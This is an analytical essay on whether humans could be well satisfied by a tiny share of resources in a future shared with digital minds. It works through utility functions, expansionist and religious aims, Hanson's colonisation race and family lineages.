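# Human aims without a limit, and whether a small share of resources can satisfy them

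## What is the small-share argument, and what does it assume about human wants?

The small-share argument in ethics concerns how humans and artificial minds might divide the resources of a very rich future. Computers may one day host minds whose lives matter morally and who need far less energy and material than humans do for the same well-being. If the economy is big enough by then, humans could live extremely well on a tiny fraction of it, such as one part in ten thousand, and the artificial minds could have the rest. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then colleagues at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made the argument in 2020.

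The small-share argument assumes that past a certain point, extra resources add little to what people care about. This seems right for food, housing and medicine, but much less so for a person who wants as many descendants as possible, whose church hopes to carry its faith to every inhabited place, or who thinks a world with more happy people is always better. The main objection to the argument starts from aims like these, which have no obvious stopping point.

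### Digital minds and super-beneficiaries

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and whose interests may matter for its own sake. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) assume that a computer of the right design could be conscious. They begin with the limits that biology sets on how long people live, how much joy they feel, and how much they gain from another house or another doctor, limits that a digital mind need not share.

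They list nine ways in which such a mind could get more well-being out of the same resources. Software can be copied quickly, so a population that would take humans centuries to reach could appear within a fraction of a lifetime. Digital minds may also need little energy. In a hypothetical example they give, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, so each unit of energy would support 120 times as much life in digital form. A mind on fast hardware might also live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Other ways are stranger. Evolution limited human pleasure through hunger, boredom and tolerance, and an engineer could leave those limits out. An engineer could even build a mind whose wants take no resources to satisfy, such as a wish that the universe contain at least fourteen stars.

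Shulman and Bostrom call a being of this kind a super-beneficiary, defined as one "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". They chose the term to replace "utility monster", the philosopher Robert Nozick's name for an imagined creature that gains so much from others' sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require giving it everything.

David Mathers, writing for Arb Research, restated the paper's case in *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* (2022) and criticised it in a companion post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*. Two of his criticisms are fair. First, a large number of digital minds is no evidence that any of them is efficient, so fast copying does not belong on a list of routes to super-beneficiaries. Second, Shulman and Bostrom cite no source for the claim that a digital mind will be cheaper to keep alive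 than a human. But the question about human wants only comes up if we grant that super-beneficiaries are possible, and the rest of the argument assumes they are.

### Three ways to divide the future

If super-beneficiaries already existed, a simple utilitarian, who wants to maximize total well-being, would have to give them everything and let humanity die out once humans stopped being useful. Many other ethical theories deny that anyone owes so much, but Shulman and Bostrom think even widely shared principles lead to trouble. For example, if a state pays everyone the same basic income and digital citizens multiply fast, the payment soon falls below what a human needs to survive.

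Their way out is a compromise, which they present by comparing three policies:

- (A) humans get 100% of resources;
- (B) super-beneficiaries get 100%;
- (C) super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

They judge C by two standards. The first is the total view, the ethical theory that ranks outcomes by the total welfare of everyone in them. On that view, they estimate, C is about 99.99% as good as B. Presumably this is because two computers can run twice as many happy minds as one, so total welfare rises in proportion to hardware, and giving up a ten-thousandth of the hardware means losing a ten-thousandth of the welfare. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, state the underlying premise that two runs of the same program contain twice as much conscious experience as one.

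The second standard is "an ordinary human perspective", from which Shulman and Bostrom say C "may also be 90+% as desirable" as A, because digital minds would make the economy many orders of magnitude larger than today's. By these estimates, one side gives up 0.01% of the value of its preferred outcome and the other gives up less than 10%, while both avoid the risk of losing nearly everything. Shulman and Bostrom therefore recommend making both A and B less likely in exchange for a better chance of C. A person might agree because she is unsure which moral theory is right, because she wants to respect people who hold other theories, or because a deal is safer than a fight.

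The figure of 0.01% is only an example. In the 2023 text, its proposers repeat the three policies and both estimates, then list some minimum shares they think one could argue for, with less confidence as the shares grow. The first is that everybody should have access to a fantastically good life. The second is that each person should have at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe. For eight billion people, that comes to 0.0008% of the total, less than a tenth of the human share in C. The third is that the humans already present should control a significant fraction, for example 10%, which is a thousand times the human share in C. Still, 0.01% makes a good test case, since an aim that does well on so little will also do well on any larger share.

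### Where the second figure comes from

Only the first estimate follows from a stated premise. Mathers's most relevant complaint is that Shulman and Bostrom never explain how a very productive economy leads to the second, the 90% figure. Humans could be fabulously rich under C and still be far better off under A. Mathers guesses that the missing step is diminishing returns: each further unit of resources adds less value than the one before, so more resources do not help people much once they have a very high standard of living.

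Other writing by Bostrom supports the guess. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) argue that after an enormous burst of growth a society could spend a small fraction of its income and "nearly max out many values that have diminishing returns in resources". They limit this claim to reasonable ranges of spending. They also say that most actors' returns to wealth diminish fairly rapidly, and suggest that the same is plausible for power. Most people, they say, would rather be certain of control over their own life than take a 10% chance of control over ten lives and a 90% chance of control over none. Bostrom made a similar point in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He observed that a person will not normally bet her whole fortune on a coin toss that might double it, and that a government will not normally risk its country for a one-in-ten chance of ten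 times the land. He took this as a sign that most resources bring people and governments diminishing returns, and warned that an AI's goals might not work this way.

These examples test whether returns diminish, but not how fast. Somebody whose satisfaction grows with the square root of wealth would refuse every one of those bets, yet would get almost nothing out of C compared with A, as the arithmetic below shows. The 90% figure therefore requires the stronger premise that returns diminish quickly, and keep doing so across a range of wealth that no human has experienced.

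Human wants may also not stay as modest as they are now. Mathers recalls that Bostrom, in an earlier essay, *Astronomical Waste*, doubted that resources beyond a certain level would make only a small difference to a human life in a world of digital minds. Such a world might have invented new, resource-intensive ways for humans to live extraordinarily well. Bostrom raised this only as a possibility, and Mathers does not accuse him of contradicting himself.

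I would press the point further than Mathers does,

 because Shulman and Bostrom supply the material themselves. They note that enhanced or uploaded humans (people whose minds engineers have copied onto computers) could share at least some of the advantages of digital minds. One of those advantages is speed, and for speed they describe the gains from extra hardware as close to proportional until the technology nears its limits. An uploaded human who wants more subjective years of life could therefore go on using more hardware, to nearly full effect, for a long while. The limits that make human wants look modest are mostly biological, and the future in which C makes sense is one that could lift them.

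### Four kinds of aim

Writing a formula for each aim makes the idea of "diminishing returns" more exact. Let *w* be the resources humans hold, as a multiple of what they hold today, so that *w* = 1 is the present and *w* = 100 is a hundredfold increase. Let *v*(*w*) be how well those resources serve a given aim.

An aim is satiable if its value has a ceiling and a modest amount of resources gets close to it. A simple example is *v* = 1 − 1/*w*, where *v* is the value, *w* is wealth as a multiple of its starting level, and the ceiling is 1. A tenfold increase in wealth brings the value to 0.9 and a hundredfold increase to 0.99, which leaves hardly anything to gain. The desire for good health and a comfortable home is plausibly satiable.

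A non-satiable aim has no upper limit, so more resources always serve it better, even if only slightly. The standard example is the logarithm, *v* = log *w*, where every tenfold increase in wealth *w* adds the same amount of value *v*. Going from ten times today's wealth to a hundred times is worth as much as going from a billion times to ten billion times.

A small share of resources leaves a resource-hungry aim mostly unfulfilled. The aim's value may keep rising steeply with resources, as with the square root, *v* = √*w*, where a hundredfold increase in resources makes the result ten times as good. Or its value may have a maximum that takes a vast amount of resources to reach. Someone who wants a particular structure built around every star in a galaxy would be content once the work was finished, but a small share might never be enough to finish it.

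A linear aim is the extreme case, with *v* = *w*, so half the resources give half the value. An aim is linear if people simply want as much of something as possible and each unit takes the same amount of resources.

These categories overlap. The square root and the linear formula are also non-satiable, since neither has a ceiling. But a non-satiable aim can still be satisfied tolerably well with very little, as with the logarithm, and this matters for the small-share argument.

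It is not always obvious which formula fits a want. The desire for a long life, for example, can be satiable or linear. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay about humanity giving up most of the resources it could reach, notes that having only a tiny share of those resources limits how long people and civilizations of a given size can last. If a life uses energy at a steady rate, its possible length is proportional to the energy available to it. Someone who wants to live well for a few thousand years therefore has a satiable aim, while someone who wants to live as long as physics permits, and values the last million years as much as the first, has a linear one.

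Positional aims, which are aims to have more than others, fit none of these formulas because they depend on rank, not on the amount held. Shulman and Bostrom mention that pleasure from status or from power over others is structurally scarce; growth cannot create more first places. C leaves the ranking among humans unchanged and puts humans as a group far below digital minds, however rich everybody becomes.

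### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that total wealth grows to 10¹² (a trillion) times today's under every policy, and that the human population stays constant. Under A, humans hold all of it, so *w* = 10¹². Under C, they hold a ten-thousandth, so *w* = 10⁸, a hundred million times what they have now. The last column gives the gain over today under C as a share of the gain under A.

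| Kind of aim | Formula | Value today | Value under C | Value under A | C's gain as a share of A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiable | 1 − 1/*w* | 0 | 0.99999999 | 0.999999999999 | almost 100% |
| Non-satiable, slow | log₁₀ *w* | 0 | 8 | 12 | 67% |
| Resource-hungry | √*w* | 1 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% |
| Linear | *w* | 1 | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 0.01% |

Shulman and Bostrom's estimate is, if anything, too cautious for satiable aims, but it is far too high for the square root and linear aims. The logarithm, which people often use as a rough description of how money affects well-being, also falls well short of 90%, even though its returns diminish a good deal.

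With logarithmic value, more growth raises C's value relative to A's, but slowly. If total wealth grows by a factor of 10ⁿ, then A brings *n* units of value and C brings *n* − 4, because a ten-thousandth share is four powers of ten smaller than the whole. The ratio of C's value to A's is therefore 1 − 4/*n*, which is 50% when wealth has grown 10⁸-fold, 80% at 10²⁰ and 90% at 10⁴⁰.

That is less absurd than it looks. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts of power, and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number of galaxies within reach at about 4 billion. If each held a hundred billion stars like the Sun, their combined output would be about 10³⁴ times what humanity uses now, and a logarithmic aim would get 88% under C. The estimate is crude, but an error of a factor of a hundred would change the result by less than one percentage point. So for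 logarithmic aims, the "90+%" is roughly right if the wealth is that of the whole reachable universe, but quite wrong if it is that of one solar system.

The same formula also gives the growth needed before C is attractive at all. Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that cheap human-level machine intelligence could raise world output by several orders of magnitude within a few years. If output grew a thousandfold, a ten-thousandth of the total would leave humans with a tenth of what they have today. They would break even only if it grew ten-thousandfold. C therefore suits only an astronomically rich world, and applying it early would impoverish people.

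Unlike with the logarithm, growth does not bring the ratio close to 100% for the square root or the linear aim. For any aim of the form *v* = *w*ᵃ, with *a* above zero, the ratio settles at the human share raised to the power *a* as the world grows richer. With a share of 0.01%, that is 1% for the square root and 0.01% for the linear aim. Even the tenth root, which looks almost flat on a graph, never gets above 40%. To reach 90%, the exponent would have to be about 0.011.

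Apart from constants, all four formulas in the table belong to a family that economists call isoelastic. They differ in their curvature, which is the percentage by which the value of an extra unit falls when wealth rises by 1%. The linear aim has curvature 0, the square root ½, the logarithm 1, and the satiable formula 2. With trillionfold growth, C delivers 90% of A's gain when the curvature is about 1.1. For the estimate to hold, people therefore need only be slightly more easily satisfied than the logarithm implies, not content with very little. But the result is sensitive to the curvature, since C delivers only 67% of A's gain when the curvature is 1, and nobody has ever had to choose between fortunes of these sizes, so no real choices show which figure is right.

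### Better off than what?

Whether C is a disaster for people with linear aims, as the last column might suggest, depends on the baseline (the situation it is compared with).

Suppose a woman wants as many oak forests to exist as possible, and values the billionth as much as the first. If today's resources are enough for one forest, her share under C is enough for a hundred million. Under A she would have had a trillion, 10,000 times as many, so under C 99.99% of the forests that could have existed never will. It is accurate to say both that she has gained enormously compared with the present and that she has lost nearly everything compared with A.

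Shulman and Bostrom measure against A when they say that C is 90+% as desirable as A, so an objection to that estimate may do the same. Their percentage also depends on what counts as zero, which they don't state. The table sets zero at today's level, but it could be set lower, at the point where life stops being worth living. If that point were at a hundredth of today's wealth, the logarithmic aim would score 71% instead of 67%, and the scores for the square root and linear aims would barely change. The choice of zero matters much less than the choice to measure against A.

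But A may not be available. The case for C is made in advance, while nobody knows who will end up with the resources, so the natural comparison is with a gamble in which humans get everything with probability *p* and digital minds get everything otherwise. If we simplify by treating B as no gain over today (it is actually worse, since humans get nothing), the last column of the table also gives, for each aim, the value of *p* at which a person who cares only about that aim, and who ranks gambles by their average value, would be indifferent between C and the gamble. With a satiable aim, she should take C unless she is practically certain of winning. With a logarithmic aim, she should take C if her chance of winning is below 67%. The threshold is 1% with a square-root aim and 0.01% with a linear aim.

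That last threshold explains why the compromise works when it does. A supporter of the total view who wants B is also linear in resources, and she prefers C to the gamble only when the humans' chance of winning is *above* one in ten thousand. The human with a linear aim of her own prefers C only when it is *below* that. There is no probability at which both of them strictly gain. C looks like a bargain because it gives a small amount to people who value the first small amount very highly, and once both parties value every unit equally, that source of mutual benefit disappears. (Other sources may remain, such as avoiding a costly conflict, or trading different kinds of resources.)

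### The objection

The objection is that some people have resource-hungry aims, that for those aims a 0.01% share delivers only a small part of what all the resources would, and that for many of those aims no amount of growth closes the gap. This is narrower than the claim that humans always want more. For people with such aims, C is not close to the best outcome, and the second of Shulman and Bostrom's estimates is false.

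This does not mean that C leaves these people worse off than they are today, and it does not yet give them a right to anything more. It also does not refute Shulman and Bostrom, who wrote about an ordinary human perspective and said "may". If aims that need vast resources are rare, their estimate could hold for most people and be badly wrong for a few. It also matters whether an aim is impartial, meaning that some good exist no matter who enjoys it or brings it about. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible may find that those who control the other 99.99% of resources are already advancing her aim. The woman with the oak forests would benefit in this way only if the digital minds also wanted oaks.

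A harder problem is that almost no one has only one aim. Most people who want something without limit also want dinner, friends and a long life, and how much they lose under C depends on how their aims combine. Suppose a man's satiable wants account for 95% of what he could gain by moving from today's world to A, and a linear aim accounts for the other 5%. C then gives him about 95% of that gain, well within Shulman and Bostrom's estimate, even though it barely advances his linear aim.

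Suppose instead that his aims add up on a common scale, with *v* = (1 − 1/*w*) + *w*/1,000,000. At today's wealth, the linear part is a millionth of a unit, and he might never notice it. It contributes 100 under C and a million under A, while everything else contributes at most 1. His score under C therefore drops to about 0.01%, nearly the same as if he cared only about the linear aim.

Both men could behave identically today, buying the same things and turning down the same bets on their savings, because they would differ only at levels of wealth far beyond anything they could now obtain. The objection applies beyond a handful of single-minded enthusiasts only if other people are like the second man, and a person's present habits are poor evidence of whether that is true of him.

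## Would a small share hold back expansion, great projects or religious missions?

Whether a small share would hold back a great ambition depends on what counts as success, how success grows with resources, whether the work has an end, and whether humans must do it themselves. Ambitious people seldom spell out these details.

The answers to the first three questions show whether an aim is satiable, resource-hungry or somewhere between. The answer to the fourth shows whether the 99.99% that policy C gives to digital minds can serve the aim too, or whether only what humans do counts. In the latter case, the aim is "human-intrinsic", like some of the goods economists study. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* discusses such goods, which leave a place for human work even after machines can do everything that people can.

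### What expansionists want

Elon Musk is the best-known living person who wants civilization to spread through space. In February 2026 his rocket company SpaceX took over his AI company xAI. In his post announcing the merger, he wrote of "scaling to make a sentient sun" and carrying "the light of consciousness to the stars" (Fortune, 2026). In May SpaceX filed to sell shares to the public. Its mission, according to the filing, is to make life multiplanetary, to understand the true nature of the universe, and to take consciousness to the stars (Fortune, 2026). Robert Bryce, who writes about energy, found another passage in which the company looks forward to a "resilient, perpetually expanding spacefaring civilization" that ultimately reaches "Kardashev Type II status".

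Jeff Bezos, who founded the rival company Blue Origin, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2023 that he would love to see a trillion people living in the solar system, because a population of that size would include a thousand Mozarts and a thousand Einsteins at any given time. He predicted at a conference in Turin in October 2025 that millions of people would live in space within a couple of decades.

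These statements are weak evidence of what either man would want to do with a galaxy. A company writes a prospectus to sell shares, and Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities* contrasts Musk's grand announcements with the more cautious filing, though someone can want a thing while doubting that he will get it. A Semafor columnist thought that Musk's companies had always been about Mars, and that he also wanted to avoid being "lapped by Jeff Bezos or anyone else". Reaching Mars is an aim that can be completed, unlike perpetual expansion, and staying ahead of Bezos is a positional aim. Musk may well hold all three aims, and a small share affects each of them differently.

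### The Kardashev scale and the star count

The Kardashev scale ranks civilizations by how much energy they can use. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed it in 1964. In its usual modern form, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Phrase Elon Musk Slipped Into SpaceX’s IPO Documents* (2026) explains to investors, a Type I civilization uses all the energy available on its planet, a Type II civilization all the energy of its star, and a Type III civilization the energy of a whole galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan later turned the three types into a continuous rating, *K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6)/10, where *P* is the civilization's power in watts. Humanity now uses 2 × 10¹³ watts, which gives it a rating of 0.7.

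The table shows what a 0.01% share leaves at each level. It assumes the Milky Way has 10¹¹ stars as bright as the Sun, which overestimates its power output because most stars are dimmer.

| Total to divide | Power in watts | Rating | Power of a 0.01% share | Rating of the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Type I planet | 10¹⁶ | 1.0 | 10¹² | 0.6 |
| The Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 | 4 × 10²² | 1.7 |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 3.2 | 4 × 10³³ | 2.8 |

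Because the rating is a logarithm, using one ten-thousandth of the total instead of all of it lowers the rating by 0.4 points, however large the total. So a person who truly cared about the rating would do fairly well under C. With the Milky Way to divide, she would see humanity's rating rise from 0.7 to 2.8. The most it could have reached is 3.2, so she would get about 84% of the possible gain.

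A share of 0.01% of the Milky Way's roughly 10¹¹ stars is about ten million stars, though estimates of the total vary, and at 400 billion the share would be forty million. SpaceX defines a Type II civilization as one "that harnesses the full energy output of our Sun". That takes one star, so this share contains about ten million times as many stars as the project needs. But if the aim is for humans to settle the galaxy, this share leaves 99.99% of it unsettled by humans, which is a near-total loss.

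Type II does become a problem if the solar system is all there is to divide, because humans then get only a ten-thousandth of the Sun's energy. Even that is a great deal by Musk's own standard. In the merger statement, which SatNow's *SpaceX Officially Announced the Acquisition of Elon Musk's Startup xAI* reproduces, he stressed that using a millionth of the Sun's energy would mean using over a million times more energy than civilization does now (about twenty million times more, by the figures above). The human share would be a hundred times that millionth. It would also easily support Bezos's trillion people, with 40 billion watts for each of them, when the average person today uses about 2,500.

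Expansionists might also care more about how far humans get than about how many stars they hold. A scattered share could serve that aim very well. If humans held one star in every ten thousand, spread evenly, they would live in every region of the galaxy. Near the Sun, stars are about six light-years apart on average, so human stars would be a little over a hundred light-years apart. If humans instead received the same number of stars in one compact block of the galaxy's disc, the block would reach only about a hundredth of the way across.

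Survival is another common reason to want expansion, and it requires few resources. If each of one hundred settlements has a 90% chance of dying out over some long period, independently of the others, the chance that all of them die out is about three in 100,000. Another ten million settlements would add almost no safety. The assumption of independence is doubtful, though. Under C, this is because every human settlement would depend on the continued goodwill of whoever controls the other 99.99%, and having more stars within the human share would not remove that risk.

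### Whose light of consciousness?

The fourth question matters most for Musk's stated mission. None of the mission's three clauses mentions humans, and a "sentient sun" would not be human either. If digital minds are conscious, as Shulman and Bostrom suppose, then a galaxy full of them carries the light of consciousness to the stars, and policy C achieves nearly all of the mission. But Musk also talks about humans in particular. In a statement that Universe Today quotes, he says that a million satellites carrying data centres would be a first step toward a Type II civilization and would help to ensure "humanity's multiplanetary future".

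So far he has not had to choose between these two aims, because the same rockets and solar panels serve both. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives a general reason to expect this kind of harmony to end. People with very different values agree today about goods such as health and wealth, because these help with almost any goal. Once a society has as much of those goods as it can use, people turn to what they value for its own sake, and they may disagree completely about that. Cheap access to space is a good of this kind. A person who wants humans at every star and a person who wants happy minds at every star can both invest in SpaceX, and their aims will conflict only when the ships arrive.

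An expansionist who wants a human galaxy does disagree with C about resources, because each star can go to either humans or digital minds, and she wants more of them to go to humans.

### Great projects, finished and unfinished

Builders began Cologne Cathedral in 1248 and finished it in 1880. They had a plan that later generations could complete, and once it was complete, more stone would not have made the cathedral more finished. A project like this fails under C only if it needs more resources than the whole human share. With ten million stars to draw on, that rules out very little that anyone has ever seriously planned. The exceptions tend to be projects meant to reach everywhere, such as a garden on every planet or a close survey of every star. Some of these are still possible if humans can share the work. Digital minds could give humans a copy of their star survey while giving up almost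 nothing, though a copy of a garden would need its own planet.

Open-ended projects differ in how steeply their resource needs rise. Chess programmers have computed tables that give perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces on the board. Each additional piece multiplies the storage needed by roughly a hundred, so somebody with a ten-thousandth of the available storage would be only two pieces behind somebody with all of it. Much of science may work like this, with each new result taking many times more resources than the last. If so, a small share would slow a research programme or leave it a few steps short, but not cripple it. The number of gardens, statues or symphonies, by contrast, grows linearly with resources, because each takes about as much as the one before. Somebody who wants as many as possible would therefore do far worse with a small share.

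*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* warns that people who want to develop their minds as far as they can could never reach the level of the strongest artificial minds without considerable resources. But it also points out that only so much matter fits around one star, and that signals would take years to pass between the parts of a mind spread over several stars. This delay weakens the warning. If it keeps the strongest minds to one star each, a share of ten million stars is enough for ten million humans to match them. The share could not give all eight billion people now alive the same opportunity, because every 800 people would have to share a star.

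### Being the greatest

Someone who wants to build the greatest work in existence has a positional aim. No minority share can guarantee success, because whoever holds the rest can build something greater. Under C, the other side has 9,999 times as much to build with. Even a majority share might not be enough against more skilful builders.

Yet the total loss is smaller than it first appears. If all eight billion people wanted to have built the greatest work in existence, one of them would succeed under A and probably none would under C, so nearly everyone would be disappointed either way. People with this aim might also compare their work only with other human works, as chess players did when they kept holding human world championships after computers had overtaken them. The size of the human share would then make no difference to their chances. Many more people would lose out under C if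 they wanted humanity as a whole to be the foremost civilization, because all of them can succeed together under A and none can under C.

L Rudolf L, who writes the blog No Set Gauge, raises a related worry about ambition in general in *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*. The best case he imagines is a country like Norway, but far richer and more static, where machines do the work and everybody lives well. A person without much capital would still have no chance "of affecting the broader world anymore". AIs would be better at poetry, art and philosophy, so nobody would care what someone had made unless they knew the person. Ambitious people would lose influence, and an income of any size would not restore it.

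*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes this passage and replies that such a future need not stay so static, partly because of space. The world has about 3,000 billionaires and the galaxy has 400 billion stars, so there would be far more worlds than rich people to own them. Founders of colonies might have to compete for settlers by offering better conditions. This answers a complaint about inequality better than one about influence. With 800 people to a star, almost anyone under C could help found a society and matter a great deal to it, but they would have no effect on the galaxy at large.

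But policy A would not solve the problem either. If humans owned everything and AIs did the work, the AIs would still write better poems. Humans would lose influence mostly because machines outperform them, and only partly because of how the two divide the stars. To regain some of it, humans would need something other than more resources, such as votes or a veto over decisions that affect everyone.

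### Religious missions

Religious aims can be larger than any expansionist's, and believers' own texts show how differently they answer the four questions.

Nikolai Fedorov, an Orthodox Christian and Moscow librarian who died in 1903, taught that humanity's single common task was to bring all of its dead back to bodily life through science. In the writings that his followers published as *The Philosophy of the Common Task*, the living gather the scattered particles of their ancestors, and the risen settle other worlds because the Earth has no room for them. It is hard to think of a bigger project, but it is finite. Demographers estimate that about 117 billion people have ever been born. If all of them shared the hundred-million-fold wealth that humans have under C in the earlier worked example, each could use several million times as much energy as an average person does today.

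Housing the resurrected would therefore be easy, but recovering who they were might be impossible with any amount of resources, and then it would not matter how resources were divided. Or it might require traces left in matter that belongs to digital minds. Fedorov's followers would then need a right to search that matter, and a larger share elsewhere would not replace that right. They would also have to do much of the work themselves, because Fedorov regarded resurrection as a duty that children owe their parents, and they would not fulfil it if digital minds raised the dead as a favour.

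Christian mission has a less certain endpoint. In the Gospel of Matthew, Jesus tells his disciples to "teach all nations", and in the Gospel of Mark to preach "to every creature". Christians have normally taken both to mean human beings. But if digital minds can also be converted, and they outnumbered humans a trillion to one, a church that had converted every human would have reached only about one creature in a trillion. The Buddhist vow to save all beings, "however innumerable" in one common translation, more clearly includes digital minds, as long as they are sentient.

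A missionary's view of C depends on whether she counts souls saved or souls lost. C offers her far more souls to save than a future with only humans in it, but every new mind that rejects her message adds to the souls lost. Resources barely affect either count, because messages take few resources to send and a digital missionary would be as easy to copy as any other software. She is limited instead by other minds' freedom to ignore her or disagree. Even a 50% share of resources wouldn't change that unless she used it to pressure them.

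She could avoid persuasion altogether by creating digital minds that believe from their first moment. Then both conflicts arise together. Each new believer needs hardware, so the aim becomes linear, and it is fair to ask whether anyone should make minds whose faith they never had a chance to question. (Religious duties to have children raise a milder version of the same question.)

Some worship never ends. In the Book of Revelation, four creatures around God's throne "rest not day and night" in praising him. These creatures, like the jinn whom God creates for worship alongside humans in the Qur'an, suggest that worship does not have to come from humans to count. A believer who wants as much praise as possible, from anyone, could be delighted with C if the digital minds were devout. One who wants his own people to build temples forever has a linear aim, and his is the clearest conflict over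 resources among the religious aims here. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives the similar example of a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god.

But scripture gives this builder little support for measuring devotion by how much is built. When Solomon dedicates his temple in the First Book of Kings, he says that even the highest heaven cannot contain God, "how much less this house". If so, a trillion temples are no closer to adequate than one. In the Gospel of Mark, a poor widow gives two small coins, and Jesus says that she has given more than all the rich, because she gave everything she had. By that standard the size of a share doesn't matter, because a people with 0.01% of the universe can give as wholeheartedly as a people with all of it.

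### Would the division hold at the frontier?

So far we have assumed that humans and digital minds each keep a fixed share. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) argued that if nobody can enforce such a rule in space, competition would favour the most expansionist colonists, whatever most people wanted.

In Hanson's model, ships that he calls seeds land at stars, found colonies there, and the colonies later send out seeds of their own. The number of new arrivals that a colony can expect to produce is

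*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*),

where *R* is the resources it has gathered by the time it launches, less the fixed cost of the launch site, *C* is the cost of a seed, and *A* is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the journey. Suppose that colonists at the front of the wave have *G* above 1, so that they multiply while keeping their place. They then have something to spare. One colony could launch a little earlier or aim a little farther, produce fewer successful colonies, and still not die out. Its descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. The process stops only when nobody can go faster without dying out, which means that the front moves at the highest average speed that still allows *G* = 1.

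In an invented example, one group of colonists travels carefully, and 1,000 of the million seeds from each colony survive. A second group travels so fast that only one seed in a million survives. The careful group has a thousand times as many successors per generation, as long as it finds empty stars. But the faster group reaches each new star first, and in Hanson's model the first to arrive keeps it.

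Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns through the "cosmic commons" and leaves charcoal behind. Colonists at the front would value whatever kept them there. Those who fell behind, if they kept their ancestors' preferences, would hurry to catch up rather than stay "to build stable long-lasting civilizations". Few of the people in this section would want to win such a race. It would leave them no time to build cathedrals, and anyone who wanted to understand the universe or fill it with worthwhile lives would have to give up most of that aim to stay in front.

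Hanson states several assumptions that his argument depends on. Colonists must differ in their values, or their values must be able to change, and colonies must be free to act on those values. Settlement must continue long enough, without running into another wave, for selection to take effect. Nobody may enforce property rights in stars that no one has reached yet. For his exact results, Hanson also assumed unchanging technology and colonists who share the same preferences and are neutral about risk. He left coordination among colonies, and slower waves of settlers who want different things, for later research. Astronomers have not found the distant, visible wall of fresh colonization that the model predicts, so it remains unconfirmed by observation.

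Policy C contradicts the assumption about property, because it is a rule about who owns unreached stars. If the rule holds at the frontier, humans and digital minds have no reason to race each other. If it fails there, 0.01% is only the share humans start with, and a small start may be enough. *Relativistic Colonization* discusses a paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who claim that a single solar system has enough matter and energy to send a probe directly to every galaxy within reach. Humans with ten million stars would have far more than they needed to try to claim everything, and so would any small faction of digital minds. C denies an expansionist permission to expand but leaves her the means, and somebody would have to enforce the limit on both humans and digital minds.

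Hanson thought rules would be especially hard to enforce on seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light, since a patrol could hardly catch them. The parties might do better to agree on the rules before launch and inspect what each of them sends. In a later essay, Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era, so a division like C remains possible if they coordinate well.

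Other writers doubt that selection would favor expansion. Hanson quotes the astronomer Michael Papagiannis, who expected the limits of growth to eliminate every civilization that did not replace material goals with spiritual ones. He also quotes Carl Sagan and William Newman, who thought aggressive civilizations would destroy themselves before colonizing much. Both arguments hold only if behavior is remarkably uniform. Sagan and Newman themselves wrote that peacefulness would have to extend to every state and individual within a civilization, whereas Hanson's argument requires only that a few exceptions survive.

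A better objection appears in *Space races*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute. Hanson's colonists make many short hops, so selection acts over many generations. If probes fly straight to distant galaxies, there are few generations, and the values of those who launch them are more likely to last. The paper adds that this long-range settlement is not designed for speed, so competition among the settlers might still change how they expand.

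In two of the cases Hanson analysed with his model, colonists do best to launch only after growth at home has slowed, because resources that are still multiplying quickly can produce more seeds if colonists wait. He took this to suggest that colonists with the winning preferences would not leave our solar system until economic growth, which has sped up over history, begins to slow. If the same holds for the first ships, which he admitted he had studied less closely, the parties would have time to agree on a division before anyone had a reason to leave.

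## What happens to people who want many descendants?

Wanting many descendants may be the most common aim without a limit, since far more people have children than plan to settle the galaxy. But among people who want descendants, some want a few children who live well, some want their family line never to die out, and some want as many descendants as possible.

The wish for a few children who live well can be satisfied. In the earlier worked example, policy C gives each person a hundred million times what the average person has now, and three or four children will not use that up. Having more children can even work against this wish. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, found that in a modern society, having a small family raised descendants' social position but reduced their number in the long run.

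### A line that never ends

Whether a family line lasts depends on who counts as part of it. Cuaresma, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions*, simulated lines that each began with one woman. They counted a line as extinct once a generation had no men or no women, so in effect her descendants could have children only with each other. Under that rule, a line is certain to die out unless women average more than about 2.7 children. When women averaged 2.1 children, 94 of 100 simulated lines died out within 20 generations.

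Real people find partners outside the family, which greatly changes the result. If each descendant has 2.1 children on average, with the same random variation, and partners come from a large population, the line has about an 82% chance of lasting as long as the population does, according to the standard formula for such processes.

Family lines that survive also merge. Chang (2016), in *Recent common ancestors of all present-day individuals*, studied a population of constant size *n* whose members pair at random. In such a population, everyone's most recent common ancestor lived about log₂ *n* generations earlier. For eight billion people, that is 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. Somewhat further back, about 80% of people are ancestors of everyone in the present population, and the rest have no living descendants. Real populations mix less freely, so the merging takes longer.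 But a woman whose line survives the first few generations can expect all of humanity to descend from her eventually, and from then on wanting more descendants is the same as wanting more humans.

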